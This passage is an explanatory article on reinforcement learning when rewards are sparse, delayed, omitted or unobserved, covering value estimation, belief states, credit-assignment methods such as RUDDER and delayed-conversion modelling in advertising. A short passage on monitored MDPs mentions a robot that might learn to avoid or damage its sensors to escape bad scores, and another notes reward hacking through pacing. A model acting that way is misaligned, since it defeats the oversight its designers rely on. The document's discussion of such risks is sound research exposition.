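# Learning values when rewards are sparse, missing or late

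## What is a learner estimating, and in what ways can its reward go missing?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step, the learner observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It then adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have applied the method to games, robotics and medicine, and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how animals come to expect food or a shock.

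Many of these methods rely on values, which are numerical estimates of how much reward will follow from the present situation. In writing on AI safety, by contrast, "value learning" often means learning what people care about. A value is easy to estimate when every action brings its reward at once, but much harder when rewards are rare or late, when an expected reward never comes, or when the learner earns a reward without finding out how large it was.

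### Reward, return and value

The reward defines the task. To train a chess program, a designer can give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. For a robot in a maze, a common choice is −1 for each step until it escapes. Neither scheme specifies how to play or where to turn.

The learner's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Later rewards usually count for less. If r₀ is the reward on the present step, r₁ the reward on the next, and so on, the return is

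G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now, and an endless stream of 1s adds up to 10 instead of infinity. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* also interprets γ as the learner's probability of surviving each step, so that the expected discounted return equals the expected undiscounted sum of rewards it collects before it dies.

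Discounting also determines whether delay lowers the return. If the maze robot receives +1 for escaping and 0 for everything else, with no discount (γ = 1), every escape has a return of exactly 1, whether it takes twenty steps or twenty thousand, so escaping faster doesn't increase the robot's return.

A return is the reward collected over one particular run. The value of a state s, usually written V(s), is the expected return from that state, averaged over everything that might happen if the learner keeps to a given way of acting, called its policy. The value of an action is the expected return from taking it in a given state and following the policy afterwards.

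An average over endlessly long futures sounds impossible to work out, and without further structure it is. The standard assumption is that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next. A problem with this property is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In an MDP with a fixed policy, values obey the Bellman equation:

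V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

R(s) is the reward expected in state s, P(s′ | s) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The equation replaces the infinite sum of future rewards with the reward expected in the current state plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow. If a state gives no reward and is equally likely to lead to a state with value 1 or a state with value 0, then with γ = 0.9 its value is 0.45.

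### Two ways to learn a value

A learner seldom knows R and P beforehand, so it has to estimate values from experience. The more obvious way is to wait. A Monte Carlo learner plays an episode (one complete run of the task, such as a game) to its end, adds up the return G that actually followed each state, and moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [G − V(s)]

The learning rate η (eta) sets how large a part. A temporal-difference learner does not wait for the end. After a single step it has a reward r and a new state s′, and it already holds an estimate for s′, however poor. It compares the old estimate with what the step has turned up:

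δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ

The prediction error, δ (delta), is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new state, minus the old estimate. A positive error is evidence that the old estimate was too low, and a negative error that it was too high. Once the estimates are exact, the errors average out to zero, although a single error can still be large when chance plays a part. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. The method converges on the correct values given enough experience, as *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* notes, even though it looks circular.

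A corridor of three rooms shows how the two methods differ. The learner walks from A to B to C and receives a reward of 1 on leaving C. There is no discount, the learning rate is 0.5 and all estimates start at 0. After one run, the Monte Carlo learner has raised its estimates for all three rooms to 0.5. The temporal-difference learner has raised only its estimate for C, because when it left A and B the next room still had an estimate of 0. Its estimate for B rises to 0.25 on the second run. Its estimate for A stays at 0 until the third run, when it rises to 0.125. By then the Monte Carlo estimates are all 0.875.

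That comparison favors Monte Carlo because the corridor is short and nothing in it is random. In a long task with many chance events, a lucky event near the end changes the estimate for every earlier state, and the learner needs many runs to average out the luck. A Monte Carlo learner also learns nothing until the run is over, whereas a temporal-difference learner can correct its estimate for the previous state as soon as it reaches a familiar one. Some methods fall between the two, such as eligibility traces, which keep a fading record of recent states so that one error can correct the estimates for several of them.

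### Four situations that look like "no reward yet"

Suppose that a learner has acted and no reward has shown up. At least four different things may have happened.

The reward may be sparse, meaning it is always visible but zero almost everywhere. The standard example is chess with a score only at the end. Every zero along the way is the true reward, but a beginner may play for a very long time before it happens to win. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) stress in *Beyond Optimism* that a learner with sparse rewards still observes every reward, including the uninformative zeros.

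A delayed reward arrives some time after the action that earned it. Rewards in chess are delayed as well as sparse, since the decisive move may come long before the checkmate, but the two properties are separate. A shop whose customers pay thirty days after delivery may take in money every day, so its rewards are delayed but not sparse. Its difficulty is matching each payment to the job that earned it.

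An omitted reward is one that the learner predicted but never received. For example, an animal hears a tone before getting food a hundred times, then hears the tone and gets no food. In conditioning experiments, such an omission tends to weaken the animal's response to the tone.

The last possibility is an unobserved reward, which counts towards the learner's total even though the learner does not see its amount. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that depends on its owner or on sensors in the home for its scores. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no bad score, but the spill is just as undesirable. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) makes the same point about a human supervisor who leaves the room. The task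 has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. Seeking the missing information is not always best for the learner. Parisi and colleagues describe a corridor with a small coin at one end and a large coin at the other, where the learner sees what a coin is worth only after pushing a button that incurs a penalty. Given enough weight on future rewards, the best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but a learner that has never pushed it cannot know this.

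The update rule shows why it matters to tell these cases apart. At the last step of a task, there is no later state to consider, so the prediction error is r − V. In this example, the current estimate V is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1.

If the environment omitted the reward, then r really is 0. The error is −0.9, and the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.81. This is the correct response, and the learner needs it to keep its estimate accurate over many runs. When a reward of 1 comes on nine runs in ten, nine errors of +0.1 balance one error of −0.9, and the estimate hovers around 0.9. If the learner discarded the zeros, its estimate would drift up to 1.

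Suppose the task is the same, with a reward of 1 on nine runs in ten, but the learner sees the outcome on only half of the runs, chosen at random. If it records 0 for each outcome it did not see, it makes the same correction as before, from 0.9 to 0.81, but the correction is now wrong because most of those runs had a reward. The estimate settles near 0.45, which is the probability that a reward comes *and* the learner sees it, instead of the probability that a reward comes. Leaving the estimate unchanged on unseen runs would keep it near 0.9, as long as the chance of seeing an outcome does not depend on the outcome. If the sensor fails more often on bad runs, good runs are overrepresented among those the learner sees, and the estimate ends up too high.

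When the missing reward is a penalty, the same mistake makes behaviour worse. Recording 0 for an unseen spill makes spilling in an empty house look better than spilling in front of the owner. Parisi and colleagues warn that a robot that gets no feedback should not conclude that all behaviour is equally desirable, or that avoiding or damaging the sensors is a good way to escape bad scores. Skipping the unseen steps doesn't always work either. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested both methods on a plant-watering task where the learner could accept a penalty to see its reward. Both methods led to policies that fell short of the best one, even when a neural network replaced the table of values.

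When a reward is delayed, a state can have value even though its immediate reward is zero. The learner should record 0 on each step of the wait. But the temporal-difference formula also includes V(s′), the value of the next state, and this keeps the estimate from falling to zero because the reward is still to come. Treating the wait as the end of the task would wrongly set V(s′) to zero too. If the learner stops observing before the reward could have appeared, which statisticians call censoring, the missing reward is only weak evidence that no reward was coming.

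| Case | Reward on this step | What to enter for r | What V(s′) should include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0 | 0 | Any reward further on |
| Delayed | 0 | 0 | The reward still to come |
| Omitted | 0 | 0 | Nothing for the reward that failed to come |
| Unobserved | Unknown to the learner | No number, or an estimate of the amount | Later rewards, as usual |

### When the learner cannot see which situation it is in

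The rows for delayed and omitted rewards differ only in the last column. To fill in that column, the learner has to know whether a reward is still coming, which it cannot see on the first step without one. Whether a reward is coming is an example of hidden state, a fact about the situation that matters for reward but that the learner cannot observe directly.

Hidden state is common. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the examples of a medical system that observes symptoms and lab results but not the disease, and a dialogue program that receives a user's words but not the user's intent. *Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Hidden State* (Hasinoff, 2003) describes an office-cleaning robot that cannot distinguish one corner from a similar corner down the hall.

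The standard formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It takes the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an ordinary MDP and adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation in each state. If the observations always revealed the true state, the problem would be an ordinary MDP. In general they don't, and a learner that reacts only to its latest observation can do very badly. Hasinoff shows this with two states that look identical but require opposite actions. A learner that always responds the same way receives at best a reward of 1 followed by −1 forever, while one that tosses a coin between the two actions averages 0 per step. A learner that could work out which state it was in would do much better than either.

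To do better, the learner can keep a belief state: a probability for each possible hidden state, given everything it has observed so far. If b is the current belief, and the learner takes action a and then observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Z

The sum over all old states s uses the transition probabilities T to predict how likely each new state is after the action. The factor O then weights each new state by how likely it was to produce the observation. Dividing by Z, the total of these weighted values over all new states, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

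In the medical case, with invented numbers, the probability of disease before a test is 0.2. The test comes back positive for 90 per cent of people with the disease and 10 per cent of people without it, and testing does not change who is ill. After a positive result, the weights are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for disease and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for no disease, so the probability of disease rises to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. If treatment earns +1 when the patient has the disease and −1 when not, the positive result raises the value of treatment from −0.6 to about +0.38 before any reward arrives.

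The belief state is a complete summary of the learner's history, so the learner can discard that history without losing anything that bears on the future. Any POMDP with finitely many states is therefore also an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman equation applies to it with V(b) in place of V(s). But solving it exactly takes a lot of computation. Hasinoff reported that the best exact methods of his day could not handle more than a few dozen states. Planning in a general POMDP is also PSPACE-complete, as Steier notes, and every known exact method for such problems can need exponential time. The problem is easier when the observations are rich enough to recover a small set of hidden states. The update above also assumes that the learner knows T and O. A learner that doesn't know them has to estimate them or rely on some memory of recent observations.

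Hidden states and unobserved rewards are different problems, though a task can contain both. Mohammedalamen and Bowling distinguish a POMDP, where the learner may not see the state but still sees its rewards, from a monitored Markov decision process, where it may not see the rewards.

A small example combines a late reward, an absent one and a hidden state. A learner finishes a job. With probability 0.9 the job earns a reward of 1, which is equally likely to arrive in any of minutes 1 to 10. With probability 0.1 the job earns nothing. The learner sees any reward the moment it arrives, but until then it cannot see whether the job has earned one.

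## How does a late reward reach the choice that earned it?

Even if every finished job in that example earned its reward and the learner always saw the reward arrive, the learner would still face the problem of credit assignment. It does other things between the job and the reward, so it has to work out which of its earlier choices brought the reward about.

### A ten-step chain

The earlier corridor now has ten rooms instead of three. The learner walks through them in order and receives a reward of 1 on leaving the tenth. There is no discount, so the true value of every room is 1. The learning rate is 0.1 and every estimate starts at 0.

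As in the shorter corridor, one-step temporal-difference learning spreads the reward's effect back one room per episode. The tenth room's estimate rises by 0.1 in episode 1, and each earlier room's first change is a tenth of the next room's. The first room's estimate therefore doesn't change until episode 10, and then only by 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth. A Monte Carlo learner raises the first room's estimate by 0.1 in episode 1. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that, in general, the first update shrinks exponentially with the number of steps between a state and the reward.

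The temporal-difference learner does better than that first update suggests. Its later updates are much larger, and its estimate for the first room passes 0.5 in episode 97, compared with episode 7 for Monte Carlo. Doubling the length of this chain would roughly double the 97 episodes. In a task with chance events or many branches, the learner may not return to the states whose estimates already reflect the reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that the number of updates needed in such tasks grows exponentially with the delay.

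The temporal-difference learner's problem is bias. Its target for the first room is its estimate for the second room, which stays too low for dozens of episodes, so the errors all have the same sign and averaging doesn't remove them.

The drawback of Monte Carlo is its high variance. Suppose each of the ten steps also brings an irrelevant reward of +1 or −1, decided by a coin toss. The return from the first room is still 1 on average, but its variance is now 10, and the learner needs about 1,000 episodes to reduce the standard error of its average to 0.1. The temporal-difference target for the same room includes only one coin toss, so its variance is 1, because the estimate for the next room is a fixed number during the update.

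### Multi-step returns and eligibility traces

A compromise is to wait for n rewards and then bootstrap. The n-step return is

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

With n = 3, the values of the last three rooms in the chain each rise by 0.1 in episode 1. The values of the three rooms before them each rise by 0.01 in episode 2, and the first room's value rises by 0.0001 in episode 4. A larger n carries the reward further back but adds more noise.

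The learner need not settle on one n. It can average all the n-step returns, giving the n-step return a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this is one-step learning, and as λ approaches 1 it becomes Monte Carlo. Eligibility traces achieve nearly the same result without waiting. The learner keeps a number for each state, its trace, which starts each episode at 0. At every step it does the following:

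1. Multiply all traces by γλ, then add 1 to the trace of the current state.
2. Act, and compute the prediction error δ in the usual way.
3. Change the estimate of every state by ηδ times that state's trace.

In the ten-room chain with γλ = 0.9, the first room's trace has faded to 0.9⁹, or about 0.387, when the reward arrives. The room's estimated value therefore rises by about 0.039 in episode 1. It would rise by 0.1 with Monte Carlo and would not change with one-step learning.

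A trace fades with time, whether or not the state mattered. If the reward came after 100 steps, the first state's trace would be about 0.00003. Setting λ close to 1 slows the fading but brings back the variance. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes recency as a reasonable heuristic for cause and effect, but one that learning could improve on.

When a neural network estimates the values, a trace stores gradients, the directions in which to move the network's weights to raise each earlier estimate. *From Past to Future* (Gupta, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) points out that these gradients become outdated as the weights change, and gives a small example in which a good outcome lowers the estimate of an earlier state. Recomputing every gradient at every step would fix this, but the computation required grows with the length of the episode. The problem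 doesn't arise when the learner keeps its values in a table.

### Adding rewards along the way

A designer can also shorten the wait by rewarding progress, but this is easy to get wrong. If each step forward in the chain earns 0.1 and the learner can turn back, it can collect more reward by moving back and forth between two rooms than by leaving.

Potential-based shaping adds intermediate rewards that a learner can't accumulate by pacing back and forth. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and every move from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). For example, if γ = 1, the ten rooms could have potentials of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, with 0 for the end of the episode. A step forward to the next room then earns 0.1 and a step back loses 0.1, so pacing earns nothing overall. Leaving the last room loses 0.9 but earns the original reward of 1, for a net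 reward of 0.1. A learner that walks straight through therefore gets 0.1 on each of its ten steps.

The best policy stays the same because the extras cancel. Over an episode they add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the final potential is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The learner's actions can't change its starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the order of the policies stays the same.

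The same sum shows that shaping lowers the value of each state by exactly its potential. If the designer could set Φ(s) equal to the true value, all the new values would be 0, and estimates that start at 0 would already be correct. But the true values are what the agent has to learn, so the designer can usually only approximate them. The difference between the true value and the potential then still has to propagate back from the late reward, which is Arjona-Medina and colleagues' main objection to shaping.

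Sometimes timing is part of the task. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks which stages of a task the learner has completed and sets the reward based on them. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to the machine, so that a taxi can earn more for driving slowly but still have a deadline for picking up its passenger. The learner chooses how long to wait before each action. The clock readings become part of the state because the same street corner has a different value before and after the deadline. In one example, two runs take the same actions and wait the same total time, but one spends a unit of that time in a state where the penalty for waiting is 1 and the other in a state where it is 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are about 6.4 and 5.1.

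### Letting a model move the reward forward

Shaping relies on a designer to identify progress. RUDDER, the method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose, tries to learn where progress happens. A model processes the episode step by step and predicts the final return at each step. The learner receives each change in the prediction as its reward for that step, which replaces the original reward at the end.

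The paper illustrates this with a watch repairer deciding whether a brand of watch is worth repairing. The repairer knows the sale price, but pays for the repair now and for delivery later. A repairer who has learned from past deliveries what this brand costs to send can add that amount to the repair bill immediately, and then only needs to average the bills.

Suppose that the third step of the ten-step chain is a choice, where left leads to a reward of 1 at the end and right leads to 0, and the learner picks each half of the time. An accurate model predicts a final reward of 0.5 for the first two steps, then 1 after left or 0 after right from then on. Each step's new reward is the change in this prediction, counting the first prediction as a change from zero. An episode that goes left therefore gives a reward of 0.5 at step one and 0.5 at step three, while an episode that goes right gives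 0.5 and then −0.5. All other steps give 0. The totals are still 1 and 0, but the learner can now compare left with right by averaging the reward that arrives right after the choice.

The theory covers tasks that end and have no discount. Any redistribution of reward that preserves each episode's total leaves the best policy unchanged, even if the model is poor. To preserve the total, the method adds the model's remaining error as a final reward. In the ideal case, the redistributed reward at each step is the difference between two successive action values. The expected future reward is then zero, so the learner can estimate an action's advantage by averaging the immediate rewards that follow it.

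This shifts the difficulty to the model, which has to connect an early event with a late return. Training the model is an ordinary prediction problem on finished episodes, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues use an LSTM, a neural network with memory cells. If the learner picked up a key early and still carries it at the end, the model can predict the return from the last state alone, and the pick-up gets no credit. To prevent this, they give the model the differences between successive states. The key then appears in the input only when the learner picks it up, so the model has to keep the pick-up in memory.

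They tested the method on artificial tasks. In The Choice, only the first action matters, and unrelated random events add noise to the final reward. In Trace-Back, the correct first two moves give an immediate reward of −50 and a reward of 150 at the end, while any other moves give an immediate reward of 50. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to solve each task over 100 trials. Q-learning is a temporal-difference method for learning action values, used here with eligibility traces.

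| Task | Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning | Best shaping variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Choice | 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 | – |
| The Choice | 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 | – |
| Trace-Back | 6 | 996 | – | 14,720 | 4,036 |
| Trace-Back | 20 | 1,049 | – | 186,874 | 35,852 |

RUDDER hardly slows down as the delay grows, which is impressive, but these numbers don't clearly support the claim that it is *exponentially* faster. For Q-learning on The Choice, increasing the delay from 10 to 20 multiplied the number of episodes needed by 2.6, from 20 to 30 by 1.8, and from 30 to 40 by 1.5. If the growth were exponential, that factor would stay constant. The missing Monte Carlo result for Trace-Back also matters because, according to the appendix, Monte Carlo would solve that task very fast.

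The results on 52 Atari video games are more mixed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared PPO, a standard method that adjusts the policy directly, with and without RUDDER. The final score was higher with RUDDER on 29 games and lower on 23. On four games that they picked for their delayed rewards, RUDDER raised the score substantially, from 56 to 192 on Bowling, 1,616 to 4,770 on Seaquest, 616 to 1,827 on Solaris and 820 to 1,350 on Venture. But the score fell from 102,916 to 23,367 on Gopher, and from 32,383 to 15,068 on Hero, where they found that the model had assigned spurious rewards. All of these scores are averages over three random seeds. RUDDER seems useful when rewards are long delayed, but risky when they already arrive promptly.

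Later work kept the idea of redistribution but varied the model. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors. One fits a reward for every step by least squares, so that the rewards in each episode add up to its return. Another skips the fitting and spreads the return evenly over all the steps. Even spreading can still favor useful actions, because they turn up more often in episodes with high returns and so get a larger average share over many episodes. At a step that makes no difference, the average share is the same whichever action the learner takes. A third method fits only a random subset of the steps in each episode, which makes the calculation simpler but less accurate.

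### Reasoning backwards from the outcome

All of these methods update only the actions that the learner took. Harutyunyan and colleagues turn the question round and ask, given that the learner reached a certain state, how likely it is that it started with action a. They write this hindsight probability as h(a | x, y), where x is the state of the choice and y the later state, and compare it with π(a | x), the probability that the policy picks a in the first place. By Bayes' rule,

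h(a | x, y) / π(a | x) = P(reach y | x, a) / P(reach y | x)

A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference to reaching y. Above 1 it helped, and below 1 it hurt.

Suppose the policy goes left a quarter of the time. Going left reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and going right with probability 0.4, so the learner reaches the goal in 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5 of its episodes. Of those successes, 0.2 / 0.5 = 40 per cent began with left. Dividing each action's share of the successes by its probability under the policy gives 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6 for left and 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8 for right. When the learner goes right and reaches a goal worth 1, it can credit 1.6 to left and 0.8 to right, so it learns about left even though it went right. Averaged over all episodes, half of which succeed, these credits come to 0.8 and 0.4, the correct values.

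The learner can estimate h by training a classifier to predict the action from the two states. A variant conditions on the final return instead of a later state.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both variants on three small tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of older methods, with 100 runs each. In one task, the first choice decides the final reward, but all the states in between look the same. Bootstrapping failed because it averaged the good and bad outcomes together at those states. Monte Carlo worked until noise was added to the intermediate rewards. With the noise, the state-based variant performed best, while the return-based variant did no better than the baseline because it had to model the noise as well. In another task, the learner couldn't see which state its action had led to. The state-based variant therefore had nothing useful to condition on, and only the return-based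 variant improved on the baseline.

These were toy problems, and the paper left larger ones for future work. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still listed learning the hindsight probabilities from limited data as an open question, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) addresses the difficulty of estimating the ratio in practice. This is difficult partly because a small error in a probability can greatly change the ratio. If the policy picks an action once in a thousand times and the classifier wrongly puts the hindsight probability at one in a hundred, an irrelevant action gets ten times the credit it should.

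### One score for the whole episode

Sometimes the learner gets a single score at the end for everything it did, as when a language model receives one mark for a long answer. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, treat the case where the score is the sum of the rewards for all the steps. Each episode then gives one equation in the unknown rewards. If three A moves and one B move score 5, and one A and two B moves also score 5, then A must be worth 1 and B worth 2. When the scores are noisy, the learner uses least squares to find the rewards that best fit many episodes. If A and B always appeared in the same proportion, the learner could not work out their separate rewards from any number of episodes.

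A person judging a self-driving car's trip may only be able to call the whole trip good or bad. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) study learning from one such label per episode. They give an algorithm whose average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. The proof assumes that the labels follow a parametric model whose form is known and whose parameters the algorithm must estimate.

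*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies how much it helps to score more often, by cutting the episode into equal segments with one score each. The benefit can depend heavily on the task. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) describes a combination lock that clicks after each digit if all the digits so far are right. With ten digits and ten options for each, a learner that always hears the clicks needs at most 100 tries, while one without clicks may have to try ten billion combinations.

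### When no reward has turned up yet

The silent lock is an extreme case of sparse reward, and better credit assignment does not help with it. Until the learner has opened the lock once, every prediction error is zero, every episode has the same score, and a hindsight ratio multiplies only zeros. RUDDER's Atari version starts training its model only after at least 32 stretches of play have been stored and returns have differed. A learner that needs ten correct choices in a row, with two options each time, succeeds by chance about once in 1,024 attempts, and one that needs thirty succeeds about once in a billion.

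The learner has to explore, and the simplest way is to take a random action now and then, which works for short chains but not long ones. Optimistic methods start all the estimates too high, so that untried actions look attractive until the learner has tested them. Novelty bonuses reward the learner for reaching states it has rarely seen. Hindsight experience replay suits tasks with many possible goals. When a robot arm misses its target, for example, the learner can store the attempt as a success at reaching the place where the arm ended up. Human demonstrations can supply the first rewards directly. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, PPO scored 0 with and without RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute to exploration. They note that other researchers had made huge improvements on the game by using human play.

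## How can a learner tell a late reward from one that will never come?

Exploration helps a learner that has never earned a reward, but not one that has finished a job and is waiting for the result, because until a reward arrives, the learner sees the same thing whether the reward is late or will never come. It can still work out how likely each explanation is.

### The probability after an empty wait

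Out of 100 jobs like the one in the earlier example, 10 never produce a reward and, on average, 9 produce one in each of minutes 1 to 10. After eight minutes, 72 jobs have produced a reward and 28 have not. Of those 28, 18 still will, so the probability that a reward is still coming is 18/28, or 0.64. After nine minutes it is 9/19, or 0.47, and after ten minutes it is 0.

The general formula needs two quantities. Let p be the probability that the job earned a reward, and F(t) the probability that an earned reward arrives within t minutes. An empty wait of t minutes can come about in two ways. Either the job earned nothing, which has probability 1 − p, or it earned a reward that takes longer than t minutes, which has probability p(1 − F(t)). By Bayes' rule,

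P(still coming | nothing after t) = p(1 − F(t)) / [(1 − p) + p(1 − F(t))]

The table shows how this probability falls for three kinds of job, all with an average delay of 5.5 minutes. In the middle column the delay is exponentially distributed, so a reward that is still on its way is as likely to arrive in the next minute as it was in the first.

| Empty minutes | p = 0.9, delay spread evenly over ten minutes | p = 0.9, exponential delay | p = 0.05, delay spread evenly over ten minutes |
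|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.026 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.010 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

The learner can stop waiting after ten minutes if delays are evenly spread, but with exponential delays it can never be certain that the reward won't come. After twenty minutes, there is still nearly one chance in five that it will. The probability that the reward is still coming also determines how large the learner's prediction errors should be during the wait.

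### What a cut-off does to the estimate

The formula takes p as known, but the learner usually has to estimate it. Suppose the learner waits five minutes for each job's reward and records 0 if none has arrived. If 90 of every 100 jobs earn a reward but only 45 of those rewards arrive within five minutes, the estimate settles at 0.45 instead of 0.9. More jobs would make the learner more confident in this estimate without correcting it. If F(5), the fraction of earned rewards that arrive within five minutes, is known to be 0.5, the learner can divide 0.45 by 0.5 to recover 0.9.

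Ignoring the jobs without a report is worse, because a job that earned nothing never produces one. That leaves only the jobs that earned a reward, and their average is 1. Vernade, Cappé and Perchet (2017), in *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, point out that this rules out an older family of methods that update an estimate only when feedback arrives.

A learner that works continuously has jobs of many ages, and it can correct for the age of each. It divides the number of rewards seen so far by the sum of F(age) over all its jobs, where F(age) is the fraction of eventual rewards that arrive by that age. Suppose it has 100 jobs, ten of each age from one to ten minutes, and 90% of jobs eventually produce a reward. The sum is 10 × (0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0) = 55, so the learner will have seen about 0.9 × 55 = 49.5 rewards. Dividing 49.5 by 55 recovers the true rate of 0.9, while dividing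 by all 100 jobs gives 0.495.

The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier. With full observation, the average over n jobs has variance 0.9 × 0.1/n = 0.09/n. With the five-minute window, the uncorrected average has variance 0.45 × 0.55/n. Doubling that average multiplies its variance by four, to 0.99/n, so the learner needs eleven times as many jobs for the same precision.

### Two jobs with the same data

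To make the correction, the learner has to know F, which it can't work out from the rewards it sees inside the window. Consider a second job that yields a reward with probability 0.45, always within five minutes and with equal probability in each minute. Its chance of yielding a reward in any one of those minutes is 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09, the same as the first job's 0.9 × 0.1. A learner that stops watching at minute five therefore sees the same distribution of rewards from both jobs, no matter how many times it repeats them. Yet it should divide by an F of 0.5 for the first job and 1 for the second. After five empty minutes, the probability that a reward is still coming is 0.82 for the first job and 0 for the second.

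Within the window, the learner can find out only the product pF(t) for each t up to five minutes. Any value of p from 0.45 to 1 fits, given a suitable F. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. In the most extreme case, described in *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues, 2020), the learner cannot distinguish an action that always earns a reward that never arrives from an action that never earns anything.

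The learner could tell the two kinds of job apart by watching some until minute ten, because about 45 in every 100 of the first kind would produce a reward after minute five, and none of the second would. Otherwise it has to assume something about the delays, and that assumption may decide the answer. If it assumed exponential delays here, the best fit would have p = 1 for both jobs, although the true values are 0.9 and 0.45. Under an exponential model, rewards become less frequent each minute, so the model fits a steady rate best when the delays are as long as possible, which pushes p to its maximum. The same ambiguity comes up when a time limit ends a language model's training run before there is a score.

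### Purchases that come weeks after the click

Much of the practical work on this problem comes from online advertising. Many advertisers pay only for conversions, which are purchases or other agreed actions by users. To decide how much to bid for an advertising slot, the system has to estimate the probability of a conversion, which may come weeks after the click.

Vernade and colleagues report figures from an analysis of data from the advertising company Criteo, in which only 35 per cent of conversions came within an hour and about 13 per cent came more than two weeks later. In Criteo's public log, 60 per cent of conversions had arrived after one day, 80 per cent after seven, 90 per cent after fourteen and 95 per cent after twenty-one, according to *Follow the Prophet* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021). The share reaches 100 per cent at thirty days because the log doesn't count later conversions.

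Waiting thirty days for every label would make the labels accurate but the data old. Month-old data contain nothing about new campaigns, which accounted for 11.3 per cent of traffic in a finding cited by Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020) in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*. At Twitter, even a five-minute delay in updating the model could do serious damage, according to Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*.

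#### Modelling the delay

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, fits two models together. For a click with features x, which describe the user and the advertisement, one model estimates f(x), the probability that the click ever leads to a conversion. The other estimates λ(x), the rate at which outstanding conversions arrive, assuming exponential delays. Each click in the log then has one of two probabilities:

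- For a conversion after d days, f(x) λ(x) exp(−λ(x)d)
- For no conversion after t days, 1 − f(x) + f(x) exp(−λ(x)t)

The second expression is the denominator of the formula for an empty wait, with f(x) in place of p. Training adjusts both models to make the whole log as probable as possible. One way to do this is the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between computing the probability that each unconverted click will still convert and refitting the models as if the click were that fraction of a conversion. If f(x) is 0.1 and the average delay is five days, a click with no conversion counts as 0.083 of a conversion after one day and 0.006 after fifteen. A fresh click therefore lowers the predicted chance of conversion only slightly, while an old one lowers it almost as much as a click known never to convert. After training, the system keeps the conversion model and discards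 the delay model.

Real delays do not follow an exponential distribution. Yasui and colleagues show that they rise and fall on a 24-hour cycle, because people browse more at certain times of day. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) adds that delays differ between advertisers, change over time, have long tails and often fit no standard curve.

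#### Weighting the examples

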